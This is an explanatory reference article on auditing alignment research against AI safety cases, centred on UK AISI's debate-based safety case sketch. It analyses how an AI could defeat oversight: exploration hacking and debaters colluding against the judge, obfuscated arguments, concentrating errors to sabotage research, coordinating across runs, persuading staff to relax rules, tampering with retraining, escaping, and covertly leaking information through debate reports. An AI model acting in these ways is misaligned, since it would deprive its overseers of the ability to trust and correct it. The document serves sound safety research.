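# Checking alignment research coverage against end-to-end safety plans and safety cases

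## What it means to check research coverage against a safety plan

Some AI developers and government bodies have begun to write down in advance why a powerful AI system would be safe to train and use. Each of these accounts depends on several separate claims. A typical one is that the model behaves in deployment as it did in training. Suppose a company trains a model to do software work and finds nothing wrong in months of tests. Those results are a reason to trust the deployed model only if this claim holds.

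Several kinds of research could bear on this claim. Researchers could give models tasks increasingly unlike the training tasks and measure how often their behaviour changes. They could study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only under test will still pass. They could also look for signs of hidden aims in the model's internal computations. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) thought that behavioural tests could become hard to rely on, because systems may adjust their behaviour to pass them, and that developers might have to rely more on evidence from the model's internals or its training process. They added that even developers did not yet understand their models at that level. So in 2024 there was research on the claim, but it was not enough to establish it. Checking research coverage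 means making this kind of judgement for every claim in a plan.

An end-to-end plan describes everything that must hold for a developer to train and deploy a dangerous AI system safely. A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases, which concern one system, from the safety frameworks that many AI companies publish, which set policy for all of a company's models. A safety case sketch is written for a hypothetical system and marks which evidence is missing.

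A link is a claim or capability without which a plan's argument fails. Coverage is the extent to which research addresses the specific claim the plan makes at each link. A field can produce hundreds of papers on a neighbouring problem without improving coverage of the link itself. A gap is a link with no research on it, or with research that falls short of what the plan needs.

### How a top claim splits into links

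Safety engineers commonly lay out a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains the method to its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). The top of the tree is a single claim, for example that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years. The engineers divide that claim into subclaims that together should be equivalent to it, and keep dividing until a piece of evidence can settle each claim at the bottom. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels.

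A small invented tree for an AI agent that runs experiments inside the company that built it might look like this:

- C. For the next year the agent can do research work inside the company without causing serious harm.
  - C1. In training, the agent learned to do the work as its developers intended.
    - C1.1. The graders could tell good work from bad, including work that no person can judge unaided. *Evidence: experiments on scalable oversight, the methods for supervising such work.*
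    - C1.2. The agent did not avoid certain behaviour in training so that training could not reinforce it. *Evidence: experiments on this avoidance, known as exploration hacking.*
  - C2. The agent behaves in deployment as it did in training. *Evidence: the research described above.*
  - C3. When the agent misbehaves all the same, a monitor catches it before the damage is serious. *Evidence: trials in which a hostile team tries to get past the monitor.*
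  - C4. Nobody outside the company steals or alters the model. *Evidence: a security audit.*

The argument is roughly that serious harm would have to come from the agent itself or from an outsider who gets hold of it. C1 and C2 make misbehaviour rare, C3 limits the harm from any that still occurs, and C4 deals with the outsider. The links in the argument are C1.1, C1.2, C2, C3 and C4, and a reader can check what supports each one. ONR recommends this structure partly because weaknesses show up as missing claims, arguments or evidence, and because a planner can use the tree to describe evidence that nobody has produced yet.

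### From reactors to frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces their roots to the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. The industry had its first major accident in 1957, when a reactor that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*.

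Accidents led other industries to adopt safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries, including civil aviation and nuclear power. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry led to a formal safety case requirement for offshore installations. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases part of its procurement standard in 1996 and by 2003 had a standard requiring them for military aircraft. These changes reflected a shift from regulators prescribing technical requirements, which operators had to show they had met, to regulators setting goals. The operator now has to argue that its own system achieves the goal, whatever technology it uses.

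Engineers wrote safety cases before they began laying them out as trees. According to Habli and colleagues, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic in the 1990s to devise the two notations that engineers still use, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Habli and colleagues also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. Haddon-Cave (2017) listed several failings that contributed to the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, including an outsourced safety case that produced a great deal of paperwork.

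Safety cases reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in 2024. Feakins and colleagues treat two papers from that year as the foundation for this work, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues argued that the goal-setting approach suits AI, as it suited other fast-moving industries, because nobody can yet specify rules that reliably keep the risk low and a few companies hold most of the expertise. On 23 August 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), announced a programme of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something like safety cases in their policies for high-capability models.

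The timing also had a technical reason. For the models of 2024, developers could mostly argue that the system was not capable enough to do serious harm, which Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. AISI, which published a template for such arguments in November 2024, pointed out that anyone who cites capability evaluations as proof of safety is making this argument implicitly. The argument fails once a model is capable of serious harm. The developer must then argue that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm (control), that it would not do harm even if it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems, themselves trustworthy, have judged it safe (deference). Buhl and colleagues judged that no well-established methods yet supported any of these arguments.

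AISI concluded that nobody could write a full safety case for much more capable models, but that people could write sketches, guess at the details and see what was missing. It expected the map of evidence and open research to show where more work was needed, which is the purpose of a coverage audit. It has since published several sketches, including *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

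*Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, February 2025) argued that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that a system is safe and keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The companion post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), describes a procedure in which the writer submits the case to a red team, which looks for faults and either returns the case with objections or passes it on to the decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in the post that they did not know how to specify the top claim, how to put a number on confidence in an argument, or how far evaluation results generalise.

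### The audit in seven steps

The procedure borrows from these practices, but a coverage audit uses a plan to find out what research exists and what is missing, whereas a regulator uses a safety case to decide whether a plant may run.

1. Fix the system and its deployment. Buhl and colleagues show how concrete this can be in an illustrative case for a model of one trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and they build in a margin for expected improvements, after which the developer has to write a new case. Without such details nobody can say whether a monitor is good enough, since the answer depends on what the model can do and what it has access to. The description should cover training as well as release. Feakins and colleagues object that AI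 safety cases concentrate on the deployment decision, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of design choices that engineers made long before the final tests.

2. Write the plan. Where a developer or institute has published one, the auditor takes its claims as they stand and marks any additions as additions. AISI advises going into detail even where the details are guesses, because people can inspect a detailed sketch for holes more easily than a high-level argument.

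3. Split the plan into links. Dividing stops when a claim is narrow enough for a particular experiment, proof or document to bear on it. ONR suggests drafting the bottom claims with the available evidence in mind. That is sensible for an engineer who has to finish a safety case and risky for an auditor, who can make a gap disappear by trimming the claim until it fits the literature.

4. Separate research links from the rest. C4 in the tree above needs guards, access controls and money more than it needs new knowledge (though research on security would help). Such a link is a non-research dependency: it needs security, time, money, law or organisation. It can sink a plan as surely as an unsolved scientific problem, but a list of papers is the wrong place to look for it.

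5. Find the best public evidence for each research link. Among the questions that ONR gives its inspectors, two carry over directly: whether the evidence is compelling support for the claim or merely information, and whether it matches the real situation. A failed attack on a safeguard also needs a second look. As AISI notes, it counts for something only if there is reason to think that the attackers were capable and had an incentive to succeed. Companies may hold better evidence than they publish, so the public record can understate what somebody somewhere knows.

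6. Score the evidence on the maturity scale below.

7. Mark where one link depends on another. Hilton and colleagues propose separate safety cases for parts of the process, such as pretraining, and Feakins and colleagues reply that this loses sight of how the parts interact. An audit that splits a plan into links runs the same risk. Some links back each other up: if the monitor in C3 works very well, the plan can tolerate some failure of C2. This is redundancy, two or more safeguards that could each carry the same link. Others fall together. An agent that can tell tests from real work undermines the behavioural tests behind C2 and also the trials of the monitor behind C3, if it misbehaves less cunningly in the trials than it would in earnest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and two good scores side by side can hide it.

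### The maturity scale

The scale is original to this reference and is modeled on the technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that NASA and other agencies use to grade a technology from basic principle to proven use. The right-hand column shows what each level would mean for C2, the claim that the agent behaves in deployment as it did in training.

| Level | Best public evidence behind the link | What it would mean for C2 |
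|---|---|---|
| 0 | No public work | Nobody has published on the claim |
| 1 | Problem stated | A paper explains how a model could behave well in training and differently afterwards |
| 2 | Method proposed | Someone describes a way to detect or prevent the change but has not tried it |
| 3 | Tested on current models | Researchers apply the method to existing models and report how often it works |
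| 4 | Tested adversarially or on production models | A red team builds models that hide the change and the method has to find them, or a developer runs it on a model that it offers to customers |
| 5 | Evidence that it holds at the capability level the plan needs | The method works on a model as capable as the one in the plan, or there are strong grounds for thinking that the result carries over |

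Levels 3 and 4 record that somebody ran a test, whatever the result. A method that a red team defeated within a day still has level 4 evidence, so the result has to be listed next to the level. Level 5 is hard to reach for any plan about a system that does not exist yet, because no one can run the experiment on that system, and the evidence has to include a reason why findings on weaker models should extend to stronger ones.

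The numbers are only a ranking, so averaging them is a mistake. A plan with nine links at level 4 and one at level 0 averages a respectable 3.6, but if the plan needs all ten links, the one at level 0 limits how far anyone can rely on it.

### Coverage and soundness

A coverage audit assesses how much research exists on each link in a plan and how far that research has progressed. It does not establish that the plan's argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers of a safety case to check both that the subclaims imply the objective and that the evidence supports the subclaims. A coverage audit does only part of the second check.

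The invented tree shows that research coverage doesn't determine whether a safety argument is sound. Suppose every link in the tree reached level 5 with favourable results. The argument would still fail, because it assumes that harm comes either from the agent or from an outsider. An employee with proper access could instruct the agent to do something terrible, and no claim in the tree covers that case. More research on C1 to C4 would not fix this, because the tree needs another claim. It is also possible that C2 is true of a given model though nobody has studied it. The audit would then report a gap even if the argument were sound. Finally, careful tests on production models might show that a claim the plan relies on is false. That link would have good coverage, but the plan would need to replace it.

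## The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case, claim by claim

Four members of AISI's alignment team, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in May 2025. They set out to argue that an AI agent capable of egregious harm would not cause it on its own initiative. This is a trustworthiness argument, and they say nobody had sketched one in detail before. They were concerned with research sabotage. A company that lets an agent do safety research will rely on the results when it trains its next model, so an agent that fakes data or slips false claims into its papers could do great damage without reaching the outside world.

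The hypothetical system is a language model somewhat better than people at AI research. The company runs two copies. One, the oracle, answers developers' questions and helps them plan research. It cannot run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days, such as how a tool that operates a computer should cache its context. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, with free use of the machines, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The detailed argument covers only the agent. A complete case would need a second argument for the oracle, which might manipulate or blackmail the staff it talks to, and a third to show that the two copies cannot secretly coordinate.

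The team chose this set-up because they think it is low-stakes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term for a setting where a handful of bad decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developers next retrain it, ρk has to be small compared with everything at stake.

### Training by debate

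Developers steer models partly by having people reward good answers, which stops working once people cannot tell which answers are good. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help people judge. A second copy of the model looks for flaws in the first copy's answer, the two argue, and training rewards the winner.

In an invented example, the agent claims that a new way of pruning the company's coding model halves its running cost with no loss of accuracy. Its opponent replies that the accuracy figure is inflated because some test problems also appear in the data the agent used to decide what to prune. The agent answers that it removed all duplicates. The opponent says that the filter caught only identical text, and that one test problem is a reworded copy of one in the pruning data. The judge can now settle the matter by comparing two short problems, without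 reading the paper or the code. In the team's plan, a model that imitates human judges gives most of these verdicts.

In the comments under the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one of the team argued that zooming in this way favours honesty more than an ordinary debate does. A debater can lose on a single inconsistency and cannot hide it among many other claims. The team defines "honest" as giving correct answers, so even an innocent mistake counts against honesty.

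### Between testing and verification

Training a model on a good debate game does not by itself show that the model is honest. The developers could test the model on thousands of questions with known answers, but no set of tests covers every input it will meet. They could instead try to prove that the model obeys a specification on every possible input, but this looks far too hard for a large neural network. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) proposes that researchers prove that any model which has fully learned the game is honest, and then collect data to show that the trained model has fully learned it.

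The team calls this an asymptotic guarantee, meaning an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The proof concerns an equilibrium of the game, a state in which neither debater could raise its expected reward by changing its policy. Because the proof depends on the rules of the game and not on any particular network, it could still apply to models much more capable than those available for testing. Real training only approaches an equilibrium, so the developers also need evidence of how close it came. The emphasis on training partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after it is developed.

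The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the system to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past ε, a slightly higher figure.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Claim 1: the system has become good at debate

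This claim can be true only if there is an equilibrium that models with realistic computing power could play. The original theory of debate assumed unlimited computing power. The team wants a proof that the second debater needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than the first. Training must also have settled, which the developers would judge from shrinking gains in reward and from outputs that look reasonable. A commenter on the forum version doubted that the developers would ever see a clear plateau, since debaters would probably keep improving with more training.

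Even if training settles, it may settle in the wrong place, where small changes in policy bring no gain but a much better policy exists further away. The team's evidence that training can find the global equilibrium is a theorem about games simple enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs. The team calls this evidence weak because a debate between language models is not such a game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) later trained two one-billion-parameter models on a version of the game. Either the first debater learned to exploit the second's weaknesses or the debates became uninformative, though models that small are a poor guide to a superhuman one.

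The team worries most about exploration hacking. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. If a debater knows a counterargument that would expose a certain kind of sabotage but never uses it, training cannot reinforce its use. The reward curve still flattens, which looks like success to the developers. If both debaters hold back in this way, they are in effect colluding against the judge.

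The plan therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from strategies they have left untried. The team lists several ideas:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and take the best, as a lower bound on what the trained model should be able to reach.
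- Hold the first debater fixed and keep training the second against it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not exploration hacking.
- Look in the model's weights for signs that some extra training data would raise its reward sharply.

The UK AI Security Institute expects to need new methods that look inside a model to find out whether the model is forgoing reward, and says nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. The problem appeals to the Institute because it has a clear target, which researchers can pursue without having to define scheming.

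A long comment on the forum version argues that this moves most of the alignment problem into the guarantee. In the worst case, the guarantee would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that the judge could check, including an arbitrary password that trial and error would never find. A developer who could do that would already have a model that tries to tell people what it knows. The objection is strong if the guarantee has to hold for any model. But the commenter also thought that developers could handle particular cases at particular levels of capability, and the sketch assumes a system that is only slightly superhuman. It is unclear how much easier that assumption makes the guarantee to achieve.

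The team also had to assume that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle in the wrong place. They describe this as "mostly a hunch" and left the evidence box in their diagram blank. Training might instead get stuck, or a very capable model might use its knowledge of the training process to steer it (gradient hacking). The team sets gradient hacking aside as beyond this system.

### Claim 2: a good debater is mostly honest

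Nobody can check a superhuman researcher's outputs against an answer key, so the team compares debate with a hypothetical procedure called M. M builds the whole tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, and consults a simulated human judge at the end of every branch. Running it would take far too much computation. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and its result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were best. Claim 2 has two parts: debate gives roughly the answers that M would give, and those answers are true.

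The main threat to the first part is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find, even when both know it is there. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but finding them would take impossibly long. The dishonest debater divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but cannot tell which. When the opponent challenges an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones.

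AISI's sketch relies on a protocol that was still unpublished in May 2025, called prover-estimator debate, which works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability. It does not have to find the flaw.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next claim.
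4. At the bottom, human judgement settles the last subclaim. The prover earns reward, here and in earlier rounds, for correctly naming the direction of the estimator's errors, in proportion to their size.

In the primality example, the estimator can give each interval a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can gain little reward by correcting these estimates. An honest prover does better because the rewards grow each round, and eventually the estimator, or the human judge in the final round, has to give an accurate answer. The honest prover then gains more than it lost in all the earlier rounds.

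This works only if the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. The majority would reverse only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong. If each of them has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In a proof with 50 necessary steps, the same 1 percent chance of error per step can add up to a 50 percent chance that the proof fails.

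When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its case or returns no answer. That protects the company from false results, but a research agent that can answer few questions is not worth deploying. The AISI team did not know how to show that stability holds for the questions that matter, and left this evidence box blank too. Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), that she admired the theory but did not think it should change views on obfuscated arguments much. Her original problem was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and delicate, and this protocol accepts neither. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that they had fixed it.

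The second part of the claim, that M's answers are true, depends on both the form of debate and the people who judge it. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that an experiment will fail but be unable to defend this step by step, so debate would miss some truths. Debate may also let some falsehoods through, because a debater can change a term's meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim will not notice.

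Random mistakes by judges average out over many verdicts, but systematic mistakes remain, and training teaches the debaters to exploit them. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving, imagined judges who always find positive-sounding claims more probable. Adding more such judges would not correct the mistake. Irving replied that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, a bias that bears directly on the sketch.

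The team proposes to check judges' answers against known answers in fields such as mathematics. They concede that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) took up the problem a week later, aiming to find protocols that report uncertainty when they cannot rely on human judgement. The model that imitates the judges could also misrepresent them deliberately. The team would use tests to show that it is not capable of such deception, but they are unsure whether this would work with more capable judge models.

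By May 2025, experiments on debate had given mixed results. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text the judges could not read. This benefit had not carried over to cases with little or no difference in information, which are closer to the plan because the model's advantage there is skill. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues later found that human judges' knowledge of things the models didn't know probably contributed to some earlier successes of simple oversight methods, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

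### Claim 3: honesty lasts through deployment

A model that was honest at the end of training may change when the questions change, or may have behaved well only while training lasted. The team therefore proposes that developers keep training the model during deployment, debating its every answer and action and retraining it on the same reward every k steps. As a stricter check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper's truth n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

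The team mostly asks for evidence that the developers have configured the retraining properly, which makes claim 3 look like the easiest of the four. But it depends heavily on claims 1 and 2, because retraining corrects a dishonest agent only if debate rewards the right answers and the agent does not avoid the strategies that would expose it. If claim 1 or 2 failed, claim 3 would probably fail too, and multiplying the four probabilities together would wrongly assume that the claims are independent.

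Retraining also happens only after the agent has acted, so the agent can take several bad actions before the next update. In a high-stakes setting, one might be enough to cause serious harm. For such settings, the team suggests generating many candidate actions and debating them before the agent carries one out. They think this might make claim 3 hold and help somewhat with claim 4.

### Claim 4: the deployment tolerates some errors

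If the first three claims hold with ε = 0.001 and the system produces a million outputs, about 1,000 will be wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the million outputs are critical, for example because they determine whether the company thinks its next model is safe.

A guarantee of success on a fraction 1 − ε of outputs limits how many fail, but not which ones. At an error rate of 0.001, if the failures are random, the expected number among the 100 critical outputs is 0.1, and there is a 90 percent chance that all 100 are correct. If the model can choose where to fail, it can get all 100 wrong, along with 900 other outputs, at the same error rate.

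Failures could cluster in bad places even if the model isn't scheming. Three of the sketch's four authors later co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The sketch's more hopeful guess is that people are better at noticing severe errors than trivial ones, so the remaining errors would mostly be harmless.

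The safety case assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, rather than relying on that guess, and tries to show that the company can survive such errors. It bounds the total loss over T decisions at the order of ρk√T + ρε′T, where ρ is the loss from the worst single decision and ε′ is the error rate. Per decision, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, while the second stays at ρε′. With an error rate of 0.001 and a million decisions, the second term comes to 1,000ρ. That loss is tolerable only if ρ is tiny, which the offline datacentre and the resets are meant to ensure.

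For research sabotage, the team bases the argument on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would produce a convincing false paper. Threat modelling would have to establish Z, and a calculation would then have to show that the agent cannot take that many bad actions in one run. Suppose Z is 10 and the million outputs are actions spread over 500 runs of 2,000 each. A run then contains two errors on average. If errors are independent, a given run has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching ten errors, and the chance that at least one of the 500 runs does is roughly 2 percent. But a model that chooses when to fail could make ten errors in each of 100 runs and none in the other 400, with the same average.

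The claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or a reason why the agent cannot concentrate them. The team notes that the argument fails if runs can coordinate, and that copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages. An agent would not need to coordinate if it could recognise the most important questions and save its errors for them.

Another gap is that retraining may make the agent more skilful, so that it needs fewer bad actions than the threat model assumed. The agent could also mislead the company with papers in which every sentence is true. In his talk, Pfau described a model that gives good individual answers but steadily steers researchers away from a direction it knows about. The sketch leaves two further threats undeveloped: malicious code hidden in what the datacentre sends out, and the agent's own escape. In the forum comments, one of the team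 called claim 4 the weakest part of the argument and said they had written too little about the chance that the deployment rules would fail, either because the system talks staff into relaxing them or because the agent tampers with its own retraining.

### The audit

The team wrote that they did not think a strong alignment argument was possible with the techniques of the time. The ratings on the maturity scale are consistent with this, as no link is above level 3. The table merges some of the smaller claims in the team's diagram.

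| Link | What the plan needs | Best evidence in the paper | Level in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 1.** An efficient equilibrium exists | A proof for debaters with realistic computing power | A forthcoming protocol that the team expects to qualify | 2 |
| Training reaches the global equilibrium | Theory or experiments on how language models learn the game | A theorem about much simpler games | 1 |
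| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | Grounds for ruling out other failures of training | None; the evidence box is blank | 1 |
| The debaters do not hack exploration | Exploration guarantees | Several untested ideas | 2 |
| **Claim 2.** Debate matches the full argument tree | A proof that obfuscated arguments do not win | The same forthcoming protocol | 2 |
| Arguments are stable | Evidence that research questions have stable arguments | None; the evidence box is blank | 1 |
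| Debate leads judges to the truth | Accurate verdicts on questions without known answers | Small experiments with human and model judges; mixed results | 3 |
| The simulated judge is faithful | Evidence that it does not misrepresent human judgement | A proposal to test whether it is capable of deception | 2 |
| **Claim 3.** The error rate stays below ε | Frequent retraining on a sound reward | A described method, with a bound that assumes a perfect training objective | 2 |
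| **Claim 4.** Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | A threat model that holds as the agent improves | An outline for one of three threats | 2 |
| The agent takes fewer than Z in a run | A limit on errors within each run | An outlined calculation that requires isolated runs | 2 |
| The company and the agent keep to the deployment rules | Security, and outside checks on the company | A suggestion of regular external verification | Not scored: largely a non-research dependency |

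## How the Institute turned missing evidence into funded research

UK AISI meant the blank evidence boxes in the debate sketch to become research projects. Under the research agenda it published alongside the sketch in May 2025, its alignment team would break alignment proposals down into safety case sketches, leaving holes where evidence was missing, and find researchers to fill them. AISI wanted people from outside the field, such as complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, and would fund some of their work.

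The team's main reason was that areas of alignment research depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. A debate protocol is useful only if someone can run it efficiently, and an experiment on today's models provides little evidence about stronger ones without a theory of why the result should carry over. Researchers who can't tell which problem matters most tend to pick one that is elegant or easy to experiment on, and other areas get too little attention. A sketch shows what each problem is for and lets a specialist work on one without mastering the whole argument. The team thought that researchers could work on most of its problems in parallel, and that there were already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists.

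The Institute started with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because honesty is easier to define than most other alignment goals. An honest system could also help with the rest of the research without a risk of sabotage.

### Fourteen open problems

The agenda lists seven empirical and seven theoretical problems from the team itself, and refers to a few more from the Alignment Research Center, a theory group. The right-hand column below shows which claim in the debate sketch each of the team's 14 problems would support.

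| Problem | What the team wanted | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model organisms of exploration hacking (empirical) | Train models to hold back on purpose, then look for ways to prevent it | 1 |
| Measuring exploration hacking (empirical) | Try out the detection ideas in the sketch | 1 |
| Eliciting bad contexts (theoretical) | Use learning theory to find inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would misbehave | 1 |
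| Debate effectiveness (empirical) | Run debates with people or current models and see whether the game works | 2 |
| Obfuscated arguments (empirical) | Build a dataset that shows whether they arise in debates between AIs | 2 |
| Prover-estimator debate (theoretical) | Reduce how accurately the prover must estimate probabilities | 2 |
| Stability in practice (empirical) | Change outputs slightly and measure the effect, with people and with models | 2 |
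| Stability thresholds (theoretical) | Find ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones | 2 |
| Deliberate mistakes (theoretical) | Show that ruling out intentional mistakes requires less stability than ruling out all of them | 2 |
| Human input (empirical) | Design and test the process by which people rule on subclaims | 2 |
| Systematic human error (theoretical) | Stop debaters from steering towards questions that people get wrong | 2 |
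| Honesty (theoretical) | Define it as something weaker than correctness, which might relax other requirements | 2 |
| Unexploitable search (empirical) | Test training methods on tasks that come with a hidden adversarial aim | 4 |
| Unexploitable search (theoretical) | Define the kind of randomness that would stop a model from exploiting its choice of answer | 4 |

Nine of the 14 problems address claim 2, that a good debater is mostly honest. Only three address claim 1, although the team's biggest worry, exploration hacking, bears on that claim. None addresses claim 3. The team discussed continued training during deployment in general terms but set no specific problem about it. It also set no problem on whether the simulated judge is faithful, or on how many bad actions a convincing act of sabotage would take.

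When UK AISI later drew up research areas for its grants, it warned readers that some areas had more detail than others largely because of what its teams and collaborators had worked on, and that the level of detail did not indicate importance. This suggests that the team still favoured familiar problems, a tendency the sketches were supposed to correct.

The team also had to decide how an experiment on a current model could support a claim about a future one. In a method called sandwiching, a less expert person works with a model and tries to match an expert, who can check the result. The team worried that tasks people can check may be unusually easy to oversee, which would hide the method's failures. In a second approach, researchers find an assumption in the safety case that they can test without superhuman tasks. In a third, a red team gives a model bad goals, another team applies an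 alignment method without knowing how the red team did it, and both teams check how much bad behaviour is left. A published test of this third kind would count as level 4 on the maturity scale.

### Progress on the gaps

The clearest progress is in theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025, a month after the sketch had relied on it, and their corrected version of July 2026 makes the conditions exact. Let *s* be the largest factor by which the subclaims' chance of error can grow in the conclusion (4 in the earlier drug example). Let *d* be the number of times the debate divides a claim. The theorem has two parts:

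- An honest prover that has a stable argument, and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, can expect a reward of at least 1/*s*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average reward to about 1/*s*^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small slack η. This holds for obfuscated arguments too.

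Together these make correct answers the prover's best strategy. A further result shows that the error rate at equilibrium is below 5ε if η is at most ε/*s*^(*d*+1).

The constants are less favorable. If *s* is 4, the debate divides claims five times, and the developers want at least 95 percent of answers to be correct (so ε is 0.01), then η must be about one in 410,000. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is about 170 billion, and with other factors, one of which is exponential in the number of subclaims at each level. This is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far less. But the equilibrium result also requires the prover to have a stable argument on all but about one question in 410,000, and to lack full knowledge of its argument no more often than that. These conditions seem unlikely to hold for research questions.

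The theorem also leaves claim 1 open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, because the reward stays below a known threshold if the prover has no suitable arguments. This check is reliable only if the estimator plays close to its best. If the estimator holds back, as it would in exploration hacking, a dishonest prover can earn more.

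People who worked on the agenda still treat this as unsolved. In 2026, Irving, Pfau and other members of AISI's alignment team left to start Resolution, a nonprofit, with researchers from Timaeus. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, to alignment. Resolution's founders wrote that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria, and that guarantees of the kind the sketch needs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks.

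The team described its approach to human error in a comment under the agenda. It assumes that people answer some small fraction of questions wrongly, and that no one knows which ones. The protocol then checks whether that many wrong answers could reverse the conclusion and, if so, reports uncertainty. This is similar to stability, because both depend on whether a few errors can overturn the result. The prover-estimator theorem does not help with human error, since it treats the human judgement at the end of the debate as correct.

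Unexploitable search concerns a different failure. Many requests have a huge number of acceptable answers, and a model could choose among them to serve its own aim, for instance by writing correct code that is easy to attack later. One remedy is to make the model choose at random among the good answers. Pfau thought the obvious way to train for this would be intractable for language and code, which have too many possible outputs. He suggested a game whose best strategy produces answers that look random to a limited set of tests.

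Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied nearly the same threat in a mathematical model of an older debate protocol that Brown-Cohen and others designed in 2024. A debater in that protocol reports probabilities, and because the judge tolerates small inaccuracies, the debater can adjust each report slightly to convey something the judge never asked about and still win with a correct verdict. The information leaked is proportional to the square of the adjustment, so each round reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a persistent bias across a run of rounds, which makes the strategy harder but gives the judge more work. They present this as a limit on the one strategy they studied. The paper is some way from giving an algorithm for unexploitable search, but it shows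 that the threat remains when it is defined precisely.

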